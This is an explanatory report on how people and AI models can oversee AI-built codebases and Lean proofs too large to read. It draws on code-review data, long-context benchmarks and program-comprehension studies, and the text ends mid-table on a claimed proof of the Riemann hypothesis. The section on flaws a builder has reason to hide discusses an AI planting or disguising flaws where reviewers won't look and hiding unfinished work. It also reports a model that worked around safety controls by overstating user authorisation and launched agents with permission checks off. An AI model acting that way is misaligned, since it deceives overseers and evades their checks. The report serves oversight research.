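# Overseeing AI-Built Artefacts Too Large for Any Person or Model to Comprehend

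## When an artefact exceeds what its overseers can take in

AI systems now write software and mathematical proofs that run to a million lines or more. The people who must decide whether to rely on this work can rarely read all of it, and the AI models that might help them cannot process all of it at once either. Two areas of research are relevant to what they can do instead: software engineering studies of how people review and understand code, and the part of AI safety research called scalable oversight.

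An *artefact* is the finished thing under review, such as a codebase or a formal proof, not the process that made it. An *overseer* is the person or AI system that must judge whether the artefact is acceptable. The overseer's *working capacity* is how much it can take in and relate at one time, or within the time available. *Scalable oversight* means methods that let a limited overseer judge work it could not judge unaided. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on code review at OpenAI, Trębacz (2025) described the aim for code as making people's ability to verify it grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

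Checking a claim about an artefact can take far less work than understanding the artefact. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard received a 12-page AI-written document that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's with a counterexample. Buzzard (2026) recounts in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he declined to read it and asked for a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line version. He scanned it for anything that might damage his computer, then confirmed that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Lean's standard mathematical library, that it asserted a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. This took under five minutes, and he then knew that the counterexample was right without having followed the argument for it.

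An overseer of software usually wants to know whether a specific claim about it is true, such as that the program never shows one customer another's data or that its ledgers balance. If someone can state the claim exactly and a machine can check it, the length of the artefact matters much less. Most claims about software do not meet both conditions, so somebody has to read the code. Understanding the code is not a substitute for checking it, because an engineer can know what a module is for and still miss the line that breaks it.

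### The human limit

The most quoted figures for how fast people can review code come from a ten-month study that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers at Cisco Systems reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it entered the shared codebase, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool that Cisco used, analysed the records and summarised its findings in CMCrossroads, a software-development site. The company advised reviewers to take on no more than 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all.

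These numbers are twenty years old and less reliable than their fame suggests. Smart Bear measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers logged per thousand lines, but nobody knew how many defects the code contained. A low density in a large change might mean that the reviewer was tired, or just that large changes contain more routine code. The developers also chose their own pace, and their speeds varied widely even for similar authors, files and sizes. Practice at Cisco also seems to have differed considerably from the advice, since 3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review, though a few enormous reviews could account for that.

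Newer data offer weak support for the same conclusion. Mariotto and colleagues (2025), as summarised in the online guide *Modern Code Review*, studied 212,687 pull requests (proposed changes that a developer submits for review) in 82 open-source projects. Between 66% and 75% of the defects that reviewers detected were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how common pull requests of that size are, as well as on how carefully people read them. Some practitioners think even 400 lines an hour is too fast and recommend 100 to 200. So 400 is a generous assumption and could be off by a factor of two or four, but an error of that size matters very little for artefacts of a million lines.

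### The model limit

A language model takes in text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Its context window is the most text it can process in one call, measured in tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens and compares them with well-known books, including *War and Peace* at roughly 753,000 tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens. EconoTimes (2026) reported that a cloud provider's catalogue lists the same window for its successor, Fable 5.2.

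The amount of text a model can use reliably, its *effective context*, is often less than the amount it accepts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's score over the full range was 24.3% lower than its score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Part of the drop occurred because some models do not accept a million tokens, so the experimenters cut out the middle of the text for them. But scores also fell for models that could accept the full text. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for learning from examples in its input stayed above 98, while its score for retrieving particular items fell from about 85 to 50.

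Code understanding held up better than retrieval for many of the models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to review software. But the code tasks were multiple-choice questions about a repository and individual changes to it, and none required the model to find everything that was wrong.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to what a reviewer does. Jain and Velingker gave models word lists about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find a run of neighbouring words with some property, such as being in alphabetical order. Several leading models did well on the simplest versions, but accuracy dropped sharply when the list also contained decoys, such as eight runs that were each in order except for one swapped pair. For most models, accuracy also dropped when the question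 changed from "find a run that fits" to "find all of them", even though the list held exactly one, so the right answer was the same. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which improved. An overseer who wants to declare a codebase free of some flaw has to ask for every instance of it, and faulty code tends to look very like correct code. However, in most runs Jain and Velingker capped the models' output at 16,000 tokens, which left little room to work through such a list in writing.

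There is less evidence on larger inputs. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions about collections of up to 10 million tokens. None of the models tested could accept the 4-million and 10-million-token collections directly, so they needed a search system or an agent that keeps notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 80 at 128,000 tokens and 51 at a million. Newer models are better, but still far from reliable at combining scattered facts. On *MLCR-AA*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of long, fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 41.7%. The benchmark has no short version of the same cases, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from length.

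Belcak and colleagues think the size of the context window matters less than all this implies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol work in short contexts, typically 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, by repeatedly condensing the history of the task. The models lost little or no accuracy on a broad set of long tasks. On software engineering tasks, performance did not collapse even when the model took only one action per context. If that holds generally, a model can work through an artefact many times larger than its window, piece by piece. However, the tasks in these experiments came with a question or goal to guide the reading, such as a bug to fix or a query to answer. A reviewer checking whether anything is wrong anywhere in an artefact has no such guide to what the condensed notes should keep.

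### A codebase of a million lines

Suppose an AI system has built a codebase of 1,000,000 lines, in 2,000 modules of 500 lines each. At ten tokens a line, that is 10 million tokens, about the length of thirteen copies of *War and Peace*. Later calculations use the same codebase.

Reading the codebase once at 400 lines an hour takes 2,500 hours. A single reader who manages two one-hour sessions a day needs five years. At that pace, fifty readers need five weeks, but each sees only 40 of the 2,000 modules. GPT-6 Astra would need at least eleven calls to take in all the text, because no call could hold more than about 9% of it.

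Reading every module once also misses faults in how modules interact. One module may store prices in cents while another reads them as dollars, and each looks right by itself. The 2,000 modules form 1,999,000 pairs (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2), any of which might have such a fault. The table shows how long exhaustive reading would take a person at 400 lines an hour, and what it would cost with a model at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, excluding any charge for the model's reasoning.

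| What the overseer reads together | Combinations | Hours for people | Cost of model input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each module alone | 2,000 | 2,500 | $100 |
| Every pair of modules | 1,999,000 | 5 million | $200,000 |
| Every trio of modules | 1.3 billion | 5 billion | $200 million |

In most of these pairs, the two items have nothing to do with each other. An overseer who knew which pairs were related could skip the rest, but identifying those pairs is a good part of the work.

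One machine reading costs only a hundred dollars, so money is now no obstacle to having a model read each part once. How reliable that reading would be is a separate question.

### The gap in practice

Artefacts of this size already exist. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean proof of another AI-found counterexample, this one to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI's model Sol wrote 1.2 million lines for it in three weeks. Buzzard compares that with Lean's mathematical library, which has 2.3 million lines and took its human contributors nine years. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 3,000 hours to read Sol's output, which took about 500 hours to produce.

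A computer checks every step of a Lean proof. Commercial software is seldom checked this way, and smaller pieces of work can overwhelm its reviewers. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that AI tools raised the volume of code at Salesforce by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines. The time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell, when it should have risen, and the two engineers concluded that reviewers were no longer really engaging with the changes. They were explaining why Salesforce had built a new review system, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem, but review times at least measure behaviour rather than opinion.

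Figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, suggest that the extra code is also held up before it reaches the main branch, the shared version of the product. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that in CircleCI's analysis of 28 million runs across thousands of teams, activity rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch fell by 7%. Review is only one possible reason, because the share of builds that succeeded had also dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low.

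In a survey of engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, Kerner (2026) reports on the news site VentureBeat. Two-thirds (67%) said that pull requests had grown. Since their teams adopted AI, 38% thought review had slowed and 25% thought it had sped up. LeadDev, a media company for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 people, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire.

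The answers about comprehension are more troubling. Although 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system.

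CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and all of these answers favour its business. They are best taken as showing only the direction of the trend, which the Salesforce records support. Few respondents could say whether less thorough reading has let more flaws through, since only 22% reported that their organisations track the defects that reach production.

### Oversight as a question of cost

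A million-line codebase is hard to oversee mostly because engineers do not have enough time. Given enough hours, a competent engineer could understand any one module and most changes to it. Discussions of scalable oversight often start instead from an AI that does something no human could ever understand. If time is the main constraint, oversight is mainly a matter of cost per unit of assurance, where assurance means justified confidence that the artefact has the properties it should. A method is worth using if it provides more assurance for the same money, or the same assurance for less.

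The argument for the view is that overseers must divide their attention among the thousands of changes an AI system makes, so each review gets only a tiny fraction of the project's budget. Many flaws that a week of study would reveal get through because the change was reviewed for twenty minutes. A review that is good enough and within budget can still fail by taking too long, either because agents sit idle until it finishes or because the harm happens first.

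Trębacz applies the same reasoning to single comments from an AI reviewer. A comment is worth making if the damage it may prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the damage done if it is wrong. The effort of checking is easy to underestimate. She says that more than once she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's digging that the model was right.

Critics of the cost view ask what it would mean to understand a single action, since a left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. Defenders of the view answer that an overseer need only judge how well a piece of work does its job, which takes less than knowing the best way to do it. With a maze, it is enough to see where the route ends and how long it took. For code, this answer works to the extent that someone can state each piece's job separately from the others. It fails for the modules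 where one uses cents and another uses dollars.

Even defenders of the view accept one exception. Some flaws may be so subtle that finding one would cost more than the entire project, which makes finding it impossible in practice. Exhaustive search soon becomes that expensive. A team with a valuable product might well pay $200,000 to have a model read every pair of modules together, but hardly anyone would pay $200 million for every trio, and reading every group of four would cost about $133 billion. A model may also miss the flaw even when it reads the right modules together.

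### Flaws that a builder has reason to hide

The flaws discussed so far have been accidental. Trębacz counts errors that a coding model introduces "accidentally or on purpose" among the risks, and the difference matters for nearly every method of oversight. Accidental flaws occur where the builder is weak, regardless of where the overseer looks, but a builder can deliberately put a flaw where nobody looks or make it resemble correct code. The motive need not be sinister, since a system that gains from appearing to have finished a task has an incentive to hide what it left undone.

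How often current models do this is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, it worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that it did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. The company found no long-horizon strategic deception, but this is somewhat less reassuring because the model was among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

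A code review that finds few defects can mean different things depending on the builder's motives. In about 15% of the reviews in an old Cisco study, developers added notes to guide the reviewer through their code, and reviewers then found barely any defects. Either the developers had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to simply confirm whatever was pointed out to them. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and firmly favoured the first explanation, which is plausible for developers who wanted their code to work. If an AI system writes both the code and the notes, and has something to hide, the second explanation becomes the more likely one.

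Reading a random sample gives some protection, because the builder cannot know in advance which parts the overseer will read. Suppose the overseer of the million-line codebase waits until the work is finished, then picks 50 of the 2,000 modules at random. A flaw inside one module has a 1 in 40 chance of being in the sample. If the builder splits the flaw between two modules that are each harmless alone, the chance that the overseer reads both is about 1 in 1,600.

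## How programmers understand systems they cannot read in full

Maintainers, the programmers who fix and extend existing software, have worked for decades on systems too large to read in full. They understand a few parts well and make assumptions about the rest. Researchers have studied how they do this since the late 1970s, mostly by giving programmers unfamiliar code and watching them work. Someone overseeing AI-built software is in much the same position as a maintainer in the first week of a new job, so the methods that work for maintainers and the mistakes they make are a reasonable guide to what an overseer can expect.

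A small program from one of these experiments makes a useful example. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, gave professional programmers a personnel database, which stored names, addresses and phone numbers and consisted of about 300 lines of Fortran. One of its 15 routines, DELETE, included these three lines:

```
STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
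IREC = 0
```

IREC is the position of the current record in the database, and NCHNGE counts the changes since the session began. The first line marks the record as deleted. The purpose of the other two lines is harder to see because it depends on code in other routines.

### Models of how people read code

*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six models of how a programmer comes to understand a program from its code. The models differ mainly in where the programmer starts.

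In Brooks's 1983 model, programmers understand a program from the top down. They guess what the whole program does, then derive narrower guesses until they can check them against the code. Someone who knows that this program is a personnel database will guess that it can find records by name, add them and delete them. To check, the programmer looks for *beacons*, features that usually signal a particular purpose. A routine named DELETE is a beacon, and so is a swap of two items inside a loop, which usually means that the code sorts something. A guess can fail because no code matches it, the same code fits several guesses, or some code remains that no guess explains. A programmer who expects DELETE to erase the record will find no line that does so and must revise the guess. The line `IREC = 0` will probably remain unexplained.

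In Shneiderman and Mayer's 1979 model, the programmer starts with the code, reads a few lines, groups them into a *chunk*, and remembers a label for the chunk instead of the lines. The first two lines above might become "mark the record as deleted and count the change". The programmer then combines chunks into larger ones, such as "carry out the user's delete command", until they can say what problem the program solves. Pennington found that programmers who are completely new to a program first work out what steps it carries out and in what order, and only then what those steps mean in the outside world. On this account, a reader of DELETE first sees a status change and a counter going up, and later realises that somebody has left the staff directory. The programs in Pennington's study were about 200 lines long.

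Letovsky's model allows both directions. The programmer opportunistically reads whatever seems likely to teach the most for the effort. The programmer builds an understanding with three layers: the program's goals, its code, and the links between the two. Code with no link to any goal has what Letovsky called a dangling purpose. For example, a reader can know exactly what `IREC = 0` does without knowing what it is for.

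Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined several of these models into one integrated model. In their model, a programmer maintains three descriptions of the program at once and can switch between them at any moment. One describes the program in terms of its code, another in terms of what its steps accomplish, and the third in terms of the application, which here is keeping staff records. Someone reading DELETE line by line might notice that it only marks records, recall that office databases often let people undo a deletion, and look for a routine that restores records. If they found none, they would return to the code.

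Familiarity seems to explain much of the difference between the models. People who have seen similar programs before can work from the top down, while others have to build up their understanding from individual lines of code. Experts also do much better on code that follows familiar patterns. However, the evidence for all of this came from small programs. Among the experiments that von Mayrhauser and Vans reviewed, only one used more than 40,000 lines of code, and only two used between 900 and 40,000.

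### Maintainers at work on large programs

The integrated model has had some testing on larger systems. Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999), in *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, observed four professionals working on real bugs in programs of at least 40,000 lines, including an operating system's kernel and a terminal emulator. Each maintainer thought aloud for about two hours. The researchers sorted 1,485 actions from the recordings into the model's three levels. The actions split fairly evenly, with 38% about the code, 29% about what its steps accomplish and 33% about the application. The maintainers switched levels 562 times, about once every three actions.

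The researchers took their categories from their own model, so it is not surprising that they found activity at all three of its levels. The differences between the maintainers are more interesting. One knew the programming language well but was new to the application. Only 14% of his actions concerned the application, and his main theory about the bug was wrong. Another knew the application and had worked on the same software before, and 47% of his actions concerned the application. This fits the idea that people without knowledge of the application have to rely on reading code. But there were only four maintainers, each with a different program and bug, so the pattern may have other causes.

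The maintainers also formed 206 hypotheses, of which 112 were about what something was or did, 85 were about how the program did something, and only 9 were about why the builders had done it that way. Vans and colleagues suggest that the maintainers either could not find out the reasons or did not care about them, and worry that fixing bugs without knowing the reasons can seriously degrade a product. Alternatively, people may ask why only once they know what and how, and two hours may have been too short for the maintainers to reach that point.

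The programmers abandoned 93 of their hypotheses, confirmed 83 and refuted 30. Dropping almost half is sensible when fixing a bug, because the maintainer can run the program afterwards to check whether the bug is gone. An overseer who wants to know whether anything is wrong has no such test. Any guess a reviewer drops without an answer could leave a flaw undetected, and few reviewers keep a list of these guesses.

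### Whether to read everything first

In the best-known experiment on reading strategy, Littman and colleagues videotaped experienced programmers as they extended a personnel database program (*Mental models and software maintenance*, 1987). Some followed a *systematic* strategy, tracing the flow of data through the program to learn how it behaved as a whole. Others followed an *as-needed* strategy, reading only what they thought the change required. Only the systematic readers made the change successfully. The researchers' explanation was that systematic reading reveals how distant parts of a program interact.

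This striking result comes from a program of only 200 lines, which takes half an hour to read at 400 lines an hour. Think-aloud studies also almost always involve few participants, because they are so laborious to analyse. And the programmers chose their own strategies, so the better ones may just have been more inclined to read everything.

The usual objection to reading systematically is that nobody can do it once a program is large, and Vans and colleagues call it unrealistic in that case. Programmers may avoid it in much smaller programs too. *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, by Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, supports the objection by citing an experiment with a program of about 600 lines, in which expert programmers ignored whatever had no direct bearing on their task.

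Karahasanović and colleagues tested the objection with 38 computer science students and a library system of 3,600 lines of Java. The students had to remove every trace of ISBNs, then add e-mail addresses for borrowers. The researchers judged that 22 students read the code systematically and 16 read it as needed. Of the systematic readers, 73% got both tasks right, compared with 50% of the others. The systematic readers took longer over the first task (a median of 53 minutes, against 39) but less time over the second (59 minutes, against 70). The two groups' median times for both tasks combined were nearly the same.

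This is only weak evidence for systematic reading. If three more of the as-needed readers had succeeded, the gap in correctness would have almost vanished. The participants had again picked their own strategies. The researchers also defined "systematic" much more loosely than the 1987 study did. A student qualified by trying to get an overview before making changes, whether from the documentation, from the code or by running the program. At 400 lines an hour, reading the whole library system would have taken nine hours, but the main session lasted only three or four. So the benefit at 3,600 lines seems to have come from a brief look at the whole system before starting. An overseer can take such a look even at a million lines, but it will not reveal most of the interactions that made systematic reading valuable.

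### Purposes scattered through the code

The interactions that as-needed readers miss often come from what Letovsky and Soloway call *delocalised plans*, where a plan is a technique for achieving a goal in a program. Readers usually recognise a plan when all its lines are next to each other, but when the lines are far apart, each reader sees a fragment and invents a purpose for it.

Letovsky and Soloway asked six professionals to add a RESTORE command to the personnel database, so that users could recover a record deleted earlier in the same session. Three of them finished within the 90 minutes allowed. One programmer, using DELETE as a template, came to the line that adds one to NCHNGE. He checked the documentation, which described NCHNGE as the number of changes to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line into RESTORE.

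Everything he did was reasonable, since the line was correct in DELETE, the documentation was accurate, and restoring a record is a change in the ordinary sense of the word. But he was not looking at the line in the main program that the count exists for. When a session ends, that line saves the database to a file only if NCHNGE is not zero. Deleting a record and then restoring it leaves the database as it was, so nothing needs saving, and RESTORE should have subtracted one. With his version, the count reached two and the program saved the file unnecessarily.

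An unnecessary save does little harm, but the same structure can produce much worse faults. Suppose RESTORE does subtract one, as Letovsky and Soloway recommend, and another programmer later extends it to cover records deleted in earlier sessions. A user deletes Smith, bringing the count to one, then restores Jones, who was deleted last week, bringing it back to zero. When the user quits, the count is zero, so the program doesn't save and both changes are lost. A reviewer could read all three pieces of code and approve each one, because DELETE adds one for a deletion, RESTORE subtracts one for a reversal, and the main program skips the save when nothing has changed. But the subtraction was correct only while every restoration undid a deletion from the same session, and the extension made that assumption false without changing the line that subtracts.

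The line `IREC = 0` caused similar trouble. One experienced programmer decided at once that it was there because a deleted record is no longer the current record. This explanation agreed with the documentation but was wrong. To save time, the program skips its search when two commands in a row concern the same person, and setting IREC to zero stops it from reusing the position of a record that is now deleted. Another programmer discovered this by following the data forward through the code.

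The readers and the original author also failed to notice a redundant check. The routine that loads the database from its file checks that there are not too many records, although the program never lets anyone create too many. The check is redundant only as long as no other program writes to the file, which is another assumption a reader cannot verify from the routine itself. Letovsky and Soloway think old code is so rarely removed because a maintainer who does not know whether a line matters will leave it in.

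They blame part of this on the documentation, which gave each variable's *role* (what it contains) but not its *goal* (what the program uses it for). A note saying that the main program uses NCHNGE to decide whether to save the file would probably have prevented the error with RESTORE. They also recommend a comment wherever the program changes a variable for a purpose other than keeping it up to date, as `IREC = 0` does. Both proposals are sensible, but neither had been tested when they were published.

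Their account of why people make these mistakes may be more useful to an overseer than the remedies. They think programmers rely on an unchecked assumption when it seems plausible, when checking it would take a lot of work, and when not much seems to depend on it. In their view, telling programmers to assume nothing will not help, because nobody could get through a program that way. Making assumptions easier to check might help.

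### Understanding a system as well as its code

In all of these experiments, someone was making a particular change. An overseer may need to know whether a whole system is sound, which could require a different kind of understanding. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers and architects for about an hour each, asking what it means to understand a function, a larger component and finally a system. They then surveyed experienced professionals and received 56 replies, eight from people they had interviewed.

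The interviewees distinguished two main levels of understanding. *Black-box* understanding of a component means knowing what it does and how to use it, and *white-box* understanding means knowing how it works inside. A programmer with black-box understanding of DELETE knows that it makes a record unavailable, while one with white-box understanding also knows that it does this by changing the status, and can explain the other two lines. Black-box understanding is often enough to use a component, but changing one generally requires white-box understanding.

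Levy and Feitelson add a level that they call *unboxable*, for knowledge that nobody can reconstruct from the code. It covers the assumptions and considerations that led the builders to design the code as they did. For instance, the builders of the personnel database may have marked records instead of erasing them because it was quicker to program, or because the law required the company to keep them. The code would be the same either way, but in one case a later programmer can safely add a routine that erases old records, and in the other the company would be breaking the law. Such knowledge tends to disappear when developers leave. One interviewee described parts of a codebase in which people could still fix bugs although nobody understood the thinking behind the module any more. (A fourth level, which mainly matters for making programs faster, concerns things like how the computer lays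 out data in memory.)

When the questions moved from components to systems, the interviewees talked less about code. They described the system's structure (its parts and how they communicate), its *flows* (the paths that control or data takes through the parts while the system does one job), and the reasons for its design. One interviewee described a tracking system that performed badly even though the tracking code was fine. Nobody would have found the cause by studying the tracker, because the fault was in another subsystem, which controlled the camera's exposure and did not adjust properly to changes in the light.

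An overseer can reduce the number of combinations to consider by following flows. Suppose that the million-line codebase has 300 main flows and that each passes through 12 of the 2,000 modules. Reading the modules of one flow together takes 15 hours at 400 lines an hour, so all 300 flows take 4,500 hours. That is less than twice as long as reading each module once, and far less than the 5 million hours needed for every pair. But somebody first has to identify the flows, and the survey respondents agreed that flows can be hard to understand from reading code alone. The choice of flows also matters, because in the personnel database, a reader who followed the delete command from the user's request to its completion would never reach the line that decides whether to save the file.

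Levy and Feitelson conclude from these answers that understanding a system differs in kind from understanding code. They read von Mayrhauser and Vans as assuming a continuum from short snippets to full systems. The disagreement matters for oversight because, if Levy and Feitelson are right, an overseer could read every line of a system and still lack something essential. If there is a continuum instead, an overseer with enough time, or a model with a large enough context window, could come to understand the system by reading more of it.

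The interviewees disagreed about whether a person can understand a system without understanding its code. One participant, a professor who had founded several companies, said that a person could do so without knowing how to program. Another said that he could understand the whole architecture of a deep learning system and still have no idea what his code did. Several stressed that low-level details tend to affect the whole design, so even an architect has to know some of them. Survey respondents agreed only weakly that one can understand a system without knowing much about the structure of its code, with an average of 0.53 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The maintainers that Vans and colleagues observed moved constantly between the code and the application, and information connecting the two was among the things they needed most often.

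Each side is probably partly right. A patient reader can recover a system's structure and most of its flows from its code. Levy and Feitelson count flows among the things that code does not reveal, but this seems too strong, since some of their interviewees recommended running a program in a debugger to see them. The obstacle to recovering structure and flows is mainly effort. The reasons for a design, however, were often never in the code, and in those cases reading it cannot recover them.

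The study raises this point but doesn't settle it. Ten of the 11 interviewees were men, all 11 came from a few companies in one country, and 81% of the survey respondents were from Israel. Levy, who conducted the interviews, was an architect with 20 years' experience, and the two researchers began with their own model and refined it as they went. They also wrote most of the survey statements to reflect their conclusions, so they expected people to agree. Respondents agreed strongly that the main flows (2.31) and main components (2.21) are important, and slightly less strongly that understanding code may require information from outside it (1.86). Neither the interviews nor the survey measured whether people who have that information make fewer mistakes.

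### Code whose builder cannot be asked

None of these studies involved code written by an AI system, so applying them to such code requires inference. The basic reading techniques should carry over because they depend more on the reader than on the author. Code that follows conventions is easier to understand from the top down, and language models have learned from enormous amounts of conventional code. But readers trust conventions. In Levy and Feitelson's survey, the statement that good names are important for understanding code received the highest score (2.59). A builder with something to hide could therefore use a reassuring name to mislead readers effectively. Even an honest builder can give a faulty routine a good name, and a hurried reader who finds the expected beacon will move on without checking the routine.

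Delocalised plans are probably as common in AI-built code as in any other. A model that changes one file at a time can make the same mistake as the programmer who copied the counter into RESTORE, and for the same reason. But AI also makes it much faster to check an assumption. A model can list every line that uses NCHNGE in seconds, including the one that decides whether to save the file. This works when the scattered pieces share a name, but less well when they share only an assumption, such as whether prices are in cents or dollars.

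The reasons for a design are the hardest part to understand. When people wrote the code, a reviewer can often ask the author. An AI system's session may have ended long ago, and a new session with the same model can read the code but has no memory of the decision. Its explanation is therefore a hypothesis, which may well be right but has no more authority than an outside reader's. Some choices may also have no reason except that the pattern was common in the code the model was trained on, and a model asked for a reason is likely to give one anyway.

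AI-built software could be better documented than most human projects. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees often had no design documents, or had documents too old to trust. An AI system works from written instructions and often writes out plans as it goes, so a team that keeps these has a record made at the time. But this record can be incomplete or self-serving, so the overseer needs some way to test it.

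An overseer can test many of the reasons given for a piece of code by experiment. Suppose a model's explanation of `IREC = 0` is that the line prevents the program from reusing the position of a deleted record. If so, removing the line, then deleting a person's record and immediately giving another command for the same person, should make the program operate on a record it ought to ignore. If nothing goes wrong, the explanation is incorrect or incomplete. If the program misbehaves, the overseer has learned what the line is for without having to trust the explanation. Each experiment checks only one explanation, so an overseer would have to reserve this method for the parts where a mistake would do serious harm.

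Several shortcuts that human developers use are less safe with AI-built systems. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees often avoided studying an outside component because it was popular or because they trusted the people who made it. A component that an AI system wrote yesterday has no other users who might have found its faults. Some interviewees also relied on tests, which let a programmer change code without fully understanding it and then check whether anything broke. One called tests an "automation of understanding". Relying on them is reasonable if they express what somebody wanted the software to do, but if the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding.

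Developers also learn a system by working on it. The interviewees recommended that newcomers fix a small bug or add a minor feature, because reading an overview is not enough. Where each person was responsible for particular components, interviewees most often estimated that about 20% of a team understood the whole package or system well. In one company whose teams built features across all the components, about half the developers could handle complex problems that affected the entire system. These are rough impressions from a few people, but they suggest that a team that leaves all changes to AI may end up with nobody who understands the system. To avoid this, a team could assign some repairs to people even when AI would finish them sooner.

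Even a team that does this will not learn from the code what the software was supposed to do. An experiment can show that removing a line makes deleted records reappear, but not whether the company wants to keep those records for a month or for seven years. The team has to get that from the people who commissioned the software, which is much easier before the system is built.

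## Checking a short formal statement instead of the whole artefact

Once the people who commissioned a system have explained what it should do, the overseer can ask whether anyone can state the important part briefly and precisely enough for a machine to check. A *specification* is a precise statement of what an artefact must do, or of what somebody has proved about it. When the specification is short, the overseer can read it and leave the rest of the checking to the machine, as Buzzard did with the Grothendieck counterexample. This works best in mathematics, where a one-line conjecture may need thousands of pages of proof.

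### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, the one that mathematicians have adopted most widely, in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem it addresses as a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. A very small Lean theorem looks like this:

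```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. Everything after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. A reader can judge the statement without looking at the proof, even if the proof is a million lines long.

Lean processes the line in two stages. A large, complicated program called the elaborator fills in everything the author left out. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the completed proof step by step against a fixed set of logical rules. A mistake in the elaborator usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects a bad proof wherever it came from. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects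 it and the model has to try again.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a mechanical check to be reliable. For a Lean theorem, it includes the statement, the definitions the statement uses, the axioms, the kernel, and the compiler and computer that run the kernel. It does not include the proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, but an author can add more, and each addition must also be trusted. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, also adds an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one from `sorry`.

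### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it is zero only at points whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture he developed with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no paper.

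Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the library has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, which he chose not to publish because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the library's Lean code at 400 lines an hour would take 42,500 hours, or about 85 years for one person reading two hours each working day.

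The library ends in five main theorems. The first is the Riemann hypothesis and the second restates it. The other three are the corresponding statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences (such as the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4), just as the zeta function is used to study primes in general.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean repository. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Volunteers answered nearly all of this within two days.

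### How volunteers answered the four questions

The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, which already contained a five-part definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not have worded it to suit their proof.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
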